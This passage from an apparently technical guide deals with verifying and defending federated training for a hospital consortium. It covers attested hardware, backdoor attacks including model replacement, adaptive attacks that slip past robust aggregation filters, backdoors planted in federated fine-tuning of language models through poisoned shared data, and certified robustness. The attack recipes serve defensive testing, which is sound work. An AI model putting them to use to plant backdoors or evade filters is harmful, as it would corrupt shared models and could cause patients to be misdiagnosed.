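George and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 100 rounds to test whether such a rule helps. In two of the rounds, a fifth of the clients sent a model that labels every image "0". Final accuracy was 49.4% with the rule and 33.1% without it. But this attack is very easy to detect, and a backdoored model, which keeps its ordinary accuracy, would probably meet the same loss limit.

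Another drawback of the basic version is that it proves only that the resulting model fits the client's data well enough, not that the client ran the agreed training. It also publishes every update, which would expose the hospitals to gradient inversion unless they added a separate mechanism to hide the updates. George and colleagues exclude collusion between clients and the server from their main threat model.

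### Attested hardware

Attested hardware can run ordinary training code without translating it into equations. The hardware signs a statement that covers the program's code, settings and initial state. The statement also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.

The statement shows only which program the machine loaded, so the hospitals still have to review the code. Rizzini and colleagues add that verification relies on the chip maker's certificates and online services. If a regulator wants to check the evidence ten years later, both may have changed or disappeared, so the hospitals should archive the certificates with the statements.

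VerifiableFL, a 2025 design, has the most complete coverage among the 13 systems. It runs each task in an "exclave", an environment that protects the integrity of a computation but holds no secrets, while a separate security processor keeps the signing keys. An auditor later assembles the signed records into a graph of the whole training run and uses it to check whether each task ran approved code, whether the noise step ran, whether any client's contribution is missing, and whether the clients kept using the datasets they had committed to. Rizzini and colleagues caution that no commodity hardware matches this design yet. An exclave also would not hide the updates from the contractor, so the hospitals would still need secure aggregation.

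Other designs protect less of the computation. Sentinel runs training outside the protected region and keeps only a recorder inside to log the order of operations and the values of important variables. A design by Kalapaaking and colleagues runs only the averaging inside enclaves. The table compares the overhead per round of these systems with that of two systems that use zero-knowledge proofs. The tests used different models and machines, so only large differences are informative.

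| What the evidence covers | System | Model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | zkFL (proof) | ResNet-18, 32 clients | 15 min | 7.5 min |
| Averaging | Kalapaaking and colleagues (hardware) | VGG16, 40 clients | 2.7 s | not reported |
| Loss on private data | PoCoFL (proof) | small digit classifier | 80 s | 0.9 s |
| Training, through a recorder | Sentinel (hardware) | MobileNetV3 | 1.5 s | 5.4 ms |
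| Training | VerifiableFL (hardware) | GPT-2 | 866 s | not reported |

Google reported in 2025 that it was using attested hardware to discover new words that people type on its Android keyboard. Phones encrypt their data and upload them with a policy that lists the permitted computations. A key service, which also runs on attested hardware, releases the decryption keys only to approved code. Google publishes the policies and code for outsiders to inspect. Because the encrypted data leave the phone, privacy depends more on the hardware than it does when clients send only masked updates.

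*WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, both published in 2025, made that dependence a greater concern. They describe physical attacks in which someone with access to a server observes the traffic between its processor and memory and recovers keys that sign attestation statements. With such a key, an attacker could produce a genuine-looking statement for a program that never ran in an enclave. The chip makers consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections.

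Attestation remains useful evidence against remote attacks, because an intruder who has only a stolen password cannot attach a device to the server's memory. It is much weaker against the contractor, which owns the server and can open it. The hospitals could require the contractor to use a machine in an independent data centre and accept attestations only from that machine, so that a key stolen from another machine would be useless. They could also check the sum with homomorphic commitments, which would expose a false average even if the hardware's keys had leaked.

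### Honest training on falsified records

None of these methods can verify whether a record is true. Suppose an intruder at one hospital adds a faint mark to 50 scans of diseased patients and relabels them as healthy. The hospital then commits to its dataset, trains as agreed, adds the required noise and sends its update. Every proof is valid and every attestation statement is genuine, but the shared model may learn to classify any scan with that mark as healthy. Rizzini and colleagues confirm that poisoning remains possible even when a system verifies both the dataset commitment and the training.

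The commitments do limit what the intruder can do next. If each hospital registers its dataset before round 1, as George and colleagues suggest, nobody can swap in new records during training without creating a mismatch with the registered data. If a doctor later notices the mark, investigators can find out whether the marked scans were in the training set. But the records were already false when the hospital registered them, so the hospitals would have to find the backdoor by other means.

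## How a backdoor enters the model and how to test for one

A backdoor is a targeted attack, which changes the model's output on a chosen subtask and leaves the rest alone. The intruder who marked 50 scans and relabelled them needs the shared model to work well otherwise, because the hospitals would not use a bad one. Other attacks aim to destroy the model's overall performance, and *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls these untargeted.

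*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that untargeted attacks are easier to detect than backdoors because they lower overall performance. An ordinary accuracy test is little use against a backdoor. If the hospitals test their model on 2,000 held-out scans, none of which contains the intruder's trigger, a backdoored model can score exactly as well as a clean one. Even if two of the scans happened to contain the trigger, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

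The tester therefore needs to measure the attack success rate as well:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output}}{\text{triggered inputs whose correct output is something else}} .$$

If the attacker wants the model to classify diseased patients as healthy, the tester adds the trigger to scans of diseased patients only. A healthy patient's scan would count as a successful attack even if the trigger did nothing.

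### Model replacement

If one hospital trains on marked scans and follows the protocol otherwise, its update makes up only 5% of the average, and the other 19 dilute it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a malicious client can cancel this dilution. It prepares a backdoored model $w^*$ and multiplies the difference between that and the current shared model by the inverse of its weight in the average. For one of 20 equal hospitals, the update and the resulting shared model are

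$$\Delta_m = 20\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w^* + \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k \neq m} \Delta_k .$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.60. Because the server averages updates from 20 hospitals, the malicious hospital multiplies the needed change of +0.10 by 20 and sends +2.0. If the other 19 updates add up to +0.04, the new value is 0.602. Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel each other, so the shared model ends up very close to the attacker's. Two compromised hospitals could get the same result by each multiplying the change by ten.

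Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall, as birds. When one malicious client multiplied its update in a single round, an attack called model replacement, the success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and ordinary accuracy was unaffected. Poisoning the client's data without multiplying the update failed in a single round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of clients malicious worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

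The attack works best on a nearly finished model, and the attacker has to know roughly how much weight its update will have. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacement as less realistic than poisoning spread over many rounds. This objection is weaker for the hospitals, since every member knows that there are 20 equal shares and that training ends after round 50.

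### How clipping slows the attack

The hospitals can prevent replacement in a single round by clipping updates, as they would for differential privacy. If they limit each update to a length of 2, one hospital can move the average by at most 2/20, or 0.1, per round, no matter how much it scales up its update. Two hospitals can move it by 0.2. If the backdoor requires the model to move a distance of 3, the attack takes at least 30 rounds with one hospital or 15 with two. Honest updates may undo some of the change during those rounds.

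Sun and colleagues tested clipping on a model that reads handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round. One malicious client took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the clipping limit on update size and stayed within it. A limit of 3, which let the attacker move the average by up to 0.1 per round, stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5, or 0.17 per round, was not enough by itself.

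With a limit of 2, two compromised hospitals could move the average by 0.2, which is more than the attacker needed in that experiment. Distances in different models are not directly comparable, but a limit that stops one malicious hospital may fail against two. The hospitals can lower the limit only so far before it shortens honest updates too. If they use secure aggregation, the contractor cannot measure individual updates, so each hospital would have to prove that its update is within the limit.

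### The main kinds of backdoor

Some triggers are artificial, such as a small pattern of pixels, and the attacker must add them to each input. A *semantic* backdoor instead responds to a natural feature, like the green cars. In the hospitals' case, it might respond to scans from one model of scanner. The attacker could then cause misdiagnoses without access to any patient's scan after training.

In a distributed-trigger attack, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, each malicious client poisons its data with only one part of the trigger pattern, and the attacker later uses the whole pattern to activate the backdoor. Malicious clients can also coordinate their timing. *CRFL* (2021) analyses a case in which several clients attack once, in the same round, and behave honestly afterwards.

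A rare-input backdoor targets inputs that hardly ever appear in the data but that a clean model would probably get right. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, made image classifiers label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The standard dataset they used contains no pictures of that airline's planes, so honest clients had no examples that would correct the error. When they gave honest clients half of these pictures with the right labels, the attack weakened but still worked fairly well. A hospital consortium might be vulnerable to the same attack on data from patients with an unusual implant.

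Honest training gradually overwrites a backdoor's hidden behaviour, and durable backdoors are designed to resist this. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) restricts the attacker's changes to parameters that honest clients rarely alter much. On a word-prediction task, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success 11 rounds after the attacker left, while the durable one stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. If the hospitals removed an intruder in round 30 and their model behaved like this one, the remaining 20 rounds would bring an ordinary backdoor below 50% success but leave a durable one above it.

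Researchers have more recently studied the federated fine-tuning of language models, although *FedGraph* (2026) still describes the effect of backdoors there as underexplored. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) examines a case with no malicious clients. The attacker plants poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced data, which honest clients then use. The trigger can be an ordinary word such as "Firstly".

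Ten clients fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and the poisoned data was spread across all the clients, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%. With 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%. The rate was much lower when fewer clients had poisoned data. At the same 10% concentration, it was below 1% with one affected client and above 60% with four.

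One client in ten corresponds to two of the 20 hospitals, but this result should not reassure them much, because a malicious hospital could poison far more than 10% of its data or alter its update directly. The experiment also suggests that the hospitals' threat model overlooks shared data sources. If all 20 buy labels from the same company or add the same public collection of scans, an attacker could poison the data at every hospital without compromising any of them.

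### Setting up the test

The tester simulates attacks on trial models, using the same software and settings as the real training. The table lists choices that would suit the hospitals.

| Choice | Versions to test |
|---|---|
| Malicious hospitals | One; two |
| Timing | Every round; only the last five rounds; only the first 25 |
| Data | The hospitals' actual division of patients; a more uneven one |
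| Trigger | A small added mark; a mark split between two hospitals; a feature of one scanner; a rare type of scan |
| Attacker | Poisons records only; also alters updates; also knows the defence and adapts to it |

In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) select clients at random because they consider it unrealistic to guarantee that malicious clients take part in every round. Random selection suits tests for phones, but not for the hospitals, which all take part in every round.

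How the data is divided among clients matters because Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit differences between clients' data. If honest hospitals treat very different patients, their updates also differ, and a poisoned update stands out less. A test that shuffles all the records and distributes them evenly among clients could therefore make a defence look better than it is.

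Tests with an adaptive attacker should assume that it knows at least the aggregation rule and its settings. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lets the attacker see every honest update before it sends its own. Two compromised hospitals could not do this if secure aggregation worked properly, so the test would be harsher than the real threat. A defence that could withstand every attack by this adversary would also withstand weaker attackers, but the tester can try only the attacks that somebody has thought of.

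The table allows 126 combinations, since splitting a mark requires more than one hospital. Six training runs for each would produce 756 models. The tester could start with the combinations that give the attacker the most power, and use small models to find out which others are worth testing in full. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite, could help because it provides standard datasets, threat models and measures for attacks on vision and language models.

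### Control runs

The tester should also train models without an attacker. A clean model may also call some marked scans healthy, just because they are difficult. If it does so for 4% of them, an attack success rate of 5% is hardly evidence of a backdoor. In a test of a pixel-pattern trigger by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, simple data poisoning scored 10% even though it had failed completely, because a tenth of the images really were birds.

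Comparing attack-free runs with and without the defence shows how much the defence lowers accuracy. In Fang and Chen's tests on small photographs, accuracy without an attack was 71.7% with plain averaging and 61.0% with the defence that lowered it most.

Another control is to run the attack with the defence switched off. If the attack still fails, the test cannot show whether the defence works. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which tests defences for models that detect network intrusions, found a low attack success rate on one dataset even with plain averaging. It attributes this to a weak classifier, not to resistance to backdoors.

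### Repeating the runs and measuring persistence

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the records. The same attack can succeed with one seed and fail with another. In some tests in *When Does Trust Help?*, the success rate varied by 0.10 to 0.31 between seeds. When the number of seeds rose from three to six, the measured success rate against one defence rose from 0.36 to 0.48, and a large difference between defences on another dataset disappeared.

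The success rate can also change from round to round. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns clients that hold different information about the same people, recommends reporting the mean and variance over seeds and training epochs, not just the final model's result. *FedBAP* (2025) reports both the average and the highest success rate over the last 20 rounds. The highest rate is useful to the hospitals because they might stop training a few rounds early.

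To measure persistence, the tester removes the attacker and continues with honest training. Zhang and colleagues call the time the backdoor survives its *lifespan*. They describe this as the first epoch in which the success rate drops below a threshold, normally 50%, but their formula gives the last epoch in which it is above the threshold. The two differ if a backdoor fades and then returns, as it did in the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The tester should state which definition applies and keep measuring after the first drop.

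### A worked result

In this invented example, the tester trains six models, each with a different seed, two malicious hospitals and the defence switched on. Each model classifies 300 marked scans of diseased patients. Five models resist the attack and one does not. The confidence intervals use the Clopper-Pearson method, as in the privacy audit.

| Model | Successes in 300 trials | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
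|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first five | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| The sixth | 45 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

As with the 300 held-out scans, no successes in 300 trials gives an upper limit of about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ trials without a success, the limit is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

The table gives 1.2% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

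These limits assume independent trials, so the 300 scans should come from 300 patients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 images, but these were rotated and cropped versions of only three original images of cars. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how the backdoor would work on a different car.

The average success rate over the six models is 2.5%, but none of the models has a rate close to that. The hospitals will use one model, so they need to know how often training produces one like the sixth. Even if all six had resisted the attack, the same formula with $n = 6$ gives an upper limit of 39% for the share of training runs that fail. The tester would need 59 runs without a failure to get this limit below 5%, and testing more scans per model would not lower it.

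### What a low success rate leaves open

The tester can calculate a success rate only for a known trigger. The tester chose the trigger in the trial models, but only the attacker knows the one in the real model, and there are too many possibilities to try. Even a ten-by-ten patch of black or white pixels can form $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

No efficient general method is likely to rule out backdoors on every possible input. Wang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network of a common type agrees with a reference function on every input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Particular backdoors may still be easy to find, but Wang and colleagues also constructed one whose triggered inputs are so rare that a search guided by gradients would almost certainly miss them.

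A low attack success rate also depends on the attacker. Sun and colleagues reported in 2019 that clipping considerably limited the known attacks. The next year, Wang and colleagues bypassed clipping with rare-input backdoors, using attackers who took part in only one round in ten. Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 defences with adaptive attacks that needed one to four malicious clients out of 20.

Such a test therefore cannot show that two compromised hospitals are unable to plant a backdoor. If the hospitals publish the list of attacks they tested, they could claim that none of those attacks changed the diagnosis of any of 300 patients in 59 training runs with two malicious hospitals.

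## Choosing and testing a filter against poisoned updates

The hospitals can also try to stop a poisoned update before it reaches the shared model. Some defences replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, and others discard suspicious updates. Each relies on an assumption about how malicious updates differ from honest ones, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

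### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients' updates, separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Both assume that most clients are honest and that honest values lie close together.

Krum, which dates from 2017, picks one client's whole update. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, update $i$ gets the score

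$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. Krum needs more than $2f + 2$ clients, and somebody has to choose $f$ in advance. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bulyan applies a trimmed mean to updates that Krum has selected, and needs at least $4f + 3$ clients.

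Suppose five hospitals, one of them malicious, each send an update for a single parameter. In the first column of results below, the honest hospitals send 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08, and the attacker sends 2.00. In the second column, the fourth honest hospital treats mostly children and sends 0.40 instead of 0.08, while the attacker sends an inconspicuous 0.06.

| Rule | Attacker sends 2.00 | Children's hospital sends 0.40, attacker sends 0.06 |
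|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest updates | 0.048 | 0.128 |
| Mean of all five | 0.438 | 0.114 |
| Median | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Trimmed mean, $f = 1$ | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Krum, $f = 1$ | 0.040 | 0.050 |

When the attacker sends 2.00, the plain mean is nine times too high, while the robust rules stay close to the honest average. When the children's hospital sends 0.40, the robust rules ignore it and treat the attacker's update as normal, so the plain mean comes closest to the honest average. If this parameter matters for children's scans, the model may read those scans poorly for as long as a robust rule is in use.

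The median also leaves an attacker some influence. Without the attacker, the median in the first case would be 0.045, so the attacker moved it by 0.005. If all one million parameters behaved like this one, the model would move by $0.005 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 5$ in the attacker's direction. That is about a tenth of the length of the honest hospitals' average update, and the attacker can repeat the shift every round.

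### Trust scores, clustering and votes on direction

FLTrust requires the server to have a small, clean dataset. The server trains on it in each round to get its own update $g_0$, then gives each client's update a trust score based on the angle $\theta_i$ between the two:

$$S_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j} \sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\,g_i .$$

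If the server's update is (3, 4), a hospital that sends (40, 30) gets a score of 0.96. The rule shrinks that update to (4, 3), so the hospital gains nothing by exaggerating. A hospital that sends (4, −3) gets a score of zero, and the rule ignores its update even if the hospital is honest. FLTrust therefore assumes that the clean data resemble every honest client's data.

FLAME groups updates by direction and discards those outside the main cluster. It then clips the rest to their median length and adds noise to the result. It assumes that a backdoored update points in an unusual direction, is unusually long, or is weak enough for the noise to erase.

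Robust learning rates use a vote on each parameter. The server adds up the signs of the clients' updates and reverses the step for that parameter if the magnitude of the sum is below a threshold $\beta$. With 20 hospitals and a threshold of 8, a split of 14 to 6 gives 8 and passes, but a split of 13 to 7 gives only 6, so the parameter moves against the majority. The assumption is that honest clients broadly agree on the direction of useful changes and that a backdoor needs changes most of them do not support.

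### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

Dang and colleagues warn that when clients' data differ severely, honest updates may already look like outliers. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the effect on three medical datasets, each split among the four to six hospitals, centres or regions that the records came from. He calculated how much influence each site had on the combined update, relative to an equal share.

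On heart-disease data, all the robust rules that could be used gave less influence to the smallest hospital, which had 30 training records. On skin images, the median instead cut the influence of the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images, to about half an equal share. The median, trimmed mean and similar rules penalised whichever institution sent the most unusual updates, whatever its size. With no attacker, the median lowered accuracy on the skin images from 49.6% to 44.3%, and Krum lowered it to 23.2%.

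A robust rule can even help an attacker. One of Malkani's attacks keeps each malicious value within one standard deviation of the honest average. On the heart data, this attack barely changed accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but lowered accuracy there by 9.5 percentage points under the median. These experiments used simple linear models and attacks meant to damage overall performance, so they show how robust rules can harm honest hospitals but not how well the rules stop backdoors.

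Excluding a hospital completely can harm its patients more. When Malkani left institutions out of training, accuracy on their own patients fell by up to 34 points on the heart data and 42 points on the skin images. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that a falsely accused participant can lose payments, suffer damage to its reputation and be excluded from later projects.

### Seventeen defences under one protocol

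Published results for different defences are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks, datasets and numbers of malicious clients. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks with a common benchmark, FLPoison. The tests covered 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training algorithm and data distribution.

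The table gives some of their average attack success rates on handwritten digits. The clients took several local training steps per round, as the hospitals do. Each average covers six backdoor attacks and one attack that changed labels without a trigger.

| Rule | Clients have similar data | Clients have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Clipping | 91.0% | 68.3% |
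| Centred clipping | 90.9% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.7% | 60.7% |
| Median | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Krum | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| Bulyan | 19.9% | 58.7% |
| FLTrust | 21.0% | 13.8% |
| FLAME | 6.3% | 40.3% |

The rules that worked best when clients had similar data did much worse when the clients' data differed. The exception was FLTrust, whose server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The benchmark's general conclusion is that almost no robust defence exists for clients with different data.

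Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from a reference, such as the previous round's result. It was the best compromise in Malkani's study of untargeted attacks, but here, against a backdoor, it was no better than a plain average. The hospitals therefore cannot use a defence's record against untargeted attacks as evidence that it stops backdoors.

The attackers in these tests did not tailor their backdoors to each defence. The 6.3% success rate against FLAME is for general-purpose attacks, and an attacker who had studied FLAME might do better.

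### Attackers who know the rule

In 2023, Fang and Chen tested a more careful attack. Their malicious clients flipped the signs of about 1% of the model's weights, choosing those that mattered least to ordinary accuracy, and adjusted the trigger to match the flipped weights. With four malicious clients out of 20, the attack had high success rates against most of the seven defences tested. The robust learning rate defence failed because changing so few weights hardly affected the vote.

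Bulyan resisted the attack longer. With two malicious clients, the attack's success rate after 100 rounds was about 10% on both image datasets. With four, the most that Bulyan allows among 20 clients, it was 61% on one and 93% on the other. Even without an attack, Bulyan lowered accuracy more than the other defences did. Fang and Chen therefore recommended it where accuracy is less important, which is hardly the case for a diagnostic model.

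Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences, using a different method for each kind of defence. They assume an attacker who knows the defence's rule and sees the honest updates before submitting its own. They ran the attacks against only seven of the defences, but argue that the other six would fail for similar reasons.

- If the rule limits each client's influence, the attacker scales its update to reach the limit.
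- If the rule discards outliers, the attacker mixes its update with the honest average and looks for the most malicious mixture that still passes.
- If the server tries to remove backdoors afterwards, the attacker makes larger changes, so that removing them would also damage ordinary accuracy.

To attack Krum, for example, the attacker sends

$$w' = \alpha\,w_m + (1 - \alpha)\,w_b ,$$

where $w_m$ is the average malicious update and $w_b$ the average honest one. It simulates the rule for different values of $\alpha$, halving the range each time, and after ten steps knows the highest value that works to within about 0.001. If the honest average for a parameter is 0.05, the attacker wants 0.60 and the limit is $\alpha = 0.2$, it sends 0.16.

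### What Hammer and Anvil proposes

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Filters and robust rules (the "anvil") stop updates that are far away. Fine-tuning the combined model on clean data (the "hammer") removes backdoors that changed the model only slightly. An attacker can defeat either defence alone by choosing the right distance, so Fenaux and colleagues propose using one of each, hoping that no distance will defeat both.

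They tested this on a classifier of small photographs with 20 clients. Besides the rules already described, they used median of means, which averages updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages, and Multi-Metrics, which keeps the 30% of updates that score best on three distance measures. The table shows how many malicious clients the attacks needed, with the attack success rate in brackets.

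| Rule | Rule alone | Rule plus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 (90%) | 4 (68%) |
| Krum | 1 (97%) | more than 8 (27%) |
| Median of means | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (85%) |
| FLAME | 2 (56%) | more than 8 (14%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (99%) | more than 8 (36%) |
| None | 1 (99.6%) | 1 (87%) |

FLAME had the lowest attack success rate for similar clients in the FLPoison table, but it failed against two informed attackers. Fenaux and colleagues call FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics undefeated when each is combined with fine-tuning, even with eight malicious clients. These combinations also resisted attack when clients had different data and on a dataset of handwritten digits.

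But "undefeated" here means the attack's success rate stayed below 50%. At 36%, more than one in three marked patients could still get the attacker's diagnosis. The hospitals expect two attackers rather than eight, so their rate might be lower, but they would have to measure it.

The combined defences also reduced accuracy to between 75% and 80%, compared with 83% to 85% for the undefended model. They need clean data equal to about 4% of the training set. The server must also see every update to run FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics.

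Fenaux and colleagues test the combined defences with attacks built for the filters alone. Their justification, that an attack optimal against the filter is also optimal against the combination, is the most doubtful step. It depends only on distance, but two updates at the same distance can change different parameters, and fine-tuning may erase one more easily than the other. An attacker could simulate both filtering and fine-tuning and search for a backdoor that survives them. Until somebody tries this, the result is promising, but the combination remains untested against a fully adaptive attacker.

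### Choosing a rule

Four questions eliminate most of the options.

| Question | Consequence |
|---|---|
| How many clients are there, and how many may be malicious? | With one attacker, Krum needs at least five clients and Bulyan seven. With two, they need seven and eleven. |
| May the server see individual updates? | If not, it cannot directly run a median, Krum, FLTrust or FLAME. |
| Does anyone have clean, representative data? | If not, FLTrust and fine-tuning are unavailable. |
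| How different are the clients' data? | If they differ greatly, avoid rules that select one update or discard outliers, unless a trial shows that honest clients keep their influence. |

The federation of 20 hospitals should have enough clients, although many medical federations are smaller. Malkani notes that the seven federations in one benchmark have between two and six members. He also warns against weighting a median by the number of records, because if one hospital has more than half the data, the weighted median is just that hospital's update. The 20 hospitals avoid this because their updates all count equally.

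Secure aggregation is a bigger obstacle, because it hides the individual updates that most of these rules compare. Researchers have built filters that work on encrypted updates or produce zero-knowledge proofs of their results, but these need more computing resources. A simpler option is to combine clipping with fine-tuning. Each hospital can clip its own update and prove that it did so, and fine-tuning needs only the combined model. Fenaux and colleagues needed four malicious clients out of 20 to break this combination, twice as many as the hospitals expect. But they published only the breaking point, so the attack's success rate with two malicious clients could be anywhere below 50%.

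The hospitals would need about 800 clean scans for fine-tuning, fewer than the 1,000 records one hospital holds. *BackFed* objects that giving clean data to the server contradicts the privacy guarantees that motivate federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a trusted client could do the fine-tuning on its own data, or that the server could use public data or records from people who agree to share them. A hospital that did the fine-tuning would make the final change to the model in each round, so an intruder there could undo the defence. Public scans may be safer if someone has checked their labels and origin.

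The hospitals can find out how different they are by running the candidate rules without an attacker and recording each hospital's influence. If the children's hospital consistently gets half the influence it would have if all hospitals counted equally, the rule is unsuitable, no matter how well it stops attacks.

### Testing the chosen rule

The tester can use the same seeds, controls and repeated runs as in the backdoor test. Testing a filter adds several requirements.

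**A filter should be tested on different attacks from those used to tune it.** Most filtering rules have settings, such as a clipping limit or the assumed number of attackers. If the tester adjusts them until a particular attack fails, that attack is no longer a fair test. The hospitals could tune the filter on attacks that add a small mark to scans, record the final settings in a dated document, and then test the filter on backdoors triggered by scans from one scanner or by a rare type of scan.

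**Both the attack code and the defence code need checking.** *BackFed* found that most published attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image, although a real attacker would have to alter the original. One attack became much weaker when the benchmark's developers corrected an impossible range of pixel values. Another attack had been tested against a faulty copy of a defence, which made the defence look worse than it was.

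**The attacker should know the rule and its settings.** The tester should write an attack for the chosen rule, starting from the recipes of Fenaux and colleagues. If the defence has several steps, the attacker should simulate all of them together. The hospitals can also report results for a weaker attacker who cannot see the honest updates. *BackFed* assumes a still weaker attacker who does not know the aggregation rule, so a low success rate in that benchmark is not evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who does.

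**The tester should report the filter's rejections separately for each honest hospital, both with and without an attack.** An average rate doesn't show whose updates were rejected. Without an attacker, the hospitals send 1,000 honest updates over 50 rounds, and a filter that rejects 5% of them discards 50. Those 50 could be two or three updates from each hospital, or every update from one hospital.

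*FUSE* (2026) is a useful template for such a report. It gives separate results for the fifth of honest updates that come from the clients for which the shared model works worst. A filter based on the length of updates rejected 22% to 36% of these, and up to 92% under one attack, while catching only 61% to 69% of the malicious updates. The paper's proposed filter rejected at most 10% of these honest updates and caught at least 86% of the malicious ones. The proposed filter's developers produced these figures, so the hospitals would want an independent test.

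When a filter correctly rejects a compromised hospital's updates, the model also loses that hospital's genuine records, so accuracy may fall even though the filter worked. Malkani separates the effect of the attack from the effect of the lost data by repeating the run without the malicious hospital. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, accuracy under the median fell by 11.3 points, of which 7.5 came from the missing data and 3.8 from the attack. Without this comparison, the hospitals might reject a filter that worked.

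## Proving a bound on what poisoned clients can change

The hospitals could look for a certificate instead of testing a filter against more attacks. A certificate is a proof that the prediction for a given input would stay the same under any poisoning within a stated limit, such as two malicious hospitals, 50 altered records or a trigger below a certain size. An attack outside the limit may still succeed, so a reviewer should check the limit first.

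Because each certificate covers one input, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. Suppose a model classifies 270 of 300 scans correctly, and 180 of those have a certificate that holds against two malicious hospitals. Its accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy is 60%. The other 90 correct predictions may also be safe, but the proof does not cover them. A certificate doesn't show that a diagnosis is right, since a program that ignored its training data and called every scan healthy would have one for every scan.

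The hospitals' model may already be poisoned when they calculate a certificate, so the proof has to show that clean training would have led to the same prediction. With such a proof, the hospitals can check each new scan as it arrives, including one with an unnoticed trigger.

### Clipping, noise and a limit on the trigger

*CRFL*, published in 2021, claims to be the first general framework for certifying federated models against backdoors. In each round, the server averages the updates, scales the model down if the length of its parameter vector exceeds a limit $\rho$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. These steps make a poisoned training run harder to distinguish from a clean one. In the last round, the server still enforces the limit but adds no noise.

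At test time, the server makes 1,000 copies of the finished model, adds fresh noise to each, and counts their predictions. Suppose 700 copies predict one diagnosis and 100 predict the runner-up. Because the copies cover only a sample of the possible noise, the server subtracts a margin from the leader's share and adds it to the runner-up's. With the paper's error tolerance of 0.1%, the margin is 0.059, which gives $p_A = 0.641$ and $p_B = 0.159$. If $p_A$ were not larger than $p_B$, the server would abstain.

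The method then calculates the largest trigger that could not have changed the result, called the certified radius. For $R$ identical attackers who all strike in the same round, the published formula simplifies to

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,R\,L\,a}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\right)}} .$$

$L$ limits how much the gradient can change when a training record changes. The attack strength $a$ is the product of the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which the attacker multiplies its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of each batch. The product in the denominator covers the rounds after the attack.

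In the paper's test on handwritten digits, one of 20 clients multiplied its update by ten and poisoned five images in each batch of 100. With those settings and the vote above, the radius is about 0.96, and a second attacker would halve it. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a 2 × 2-pixel white patch on a black background has a size of 2. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of 1.99, so the certificate would not cover this small patch.

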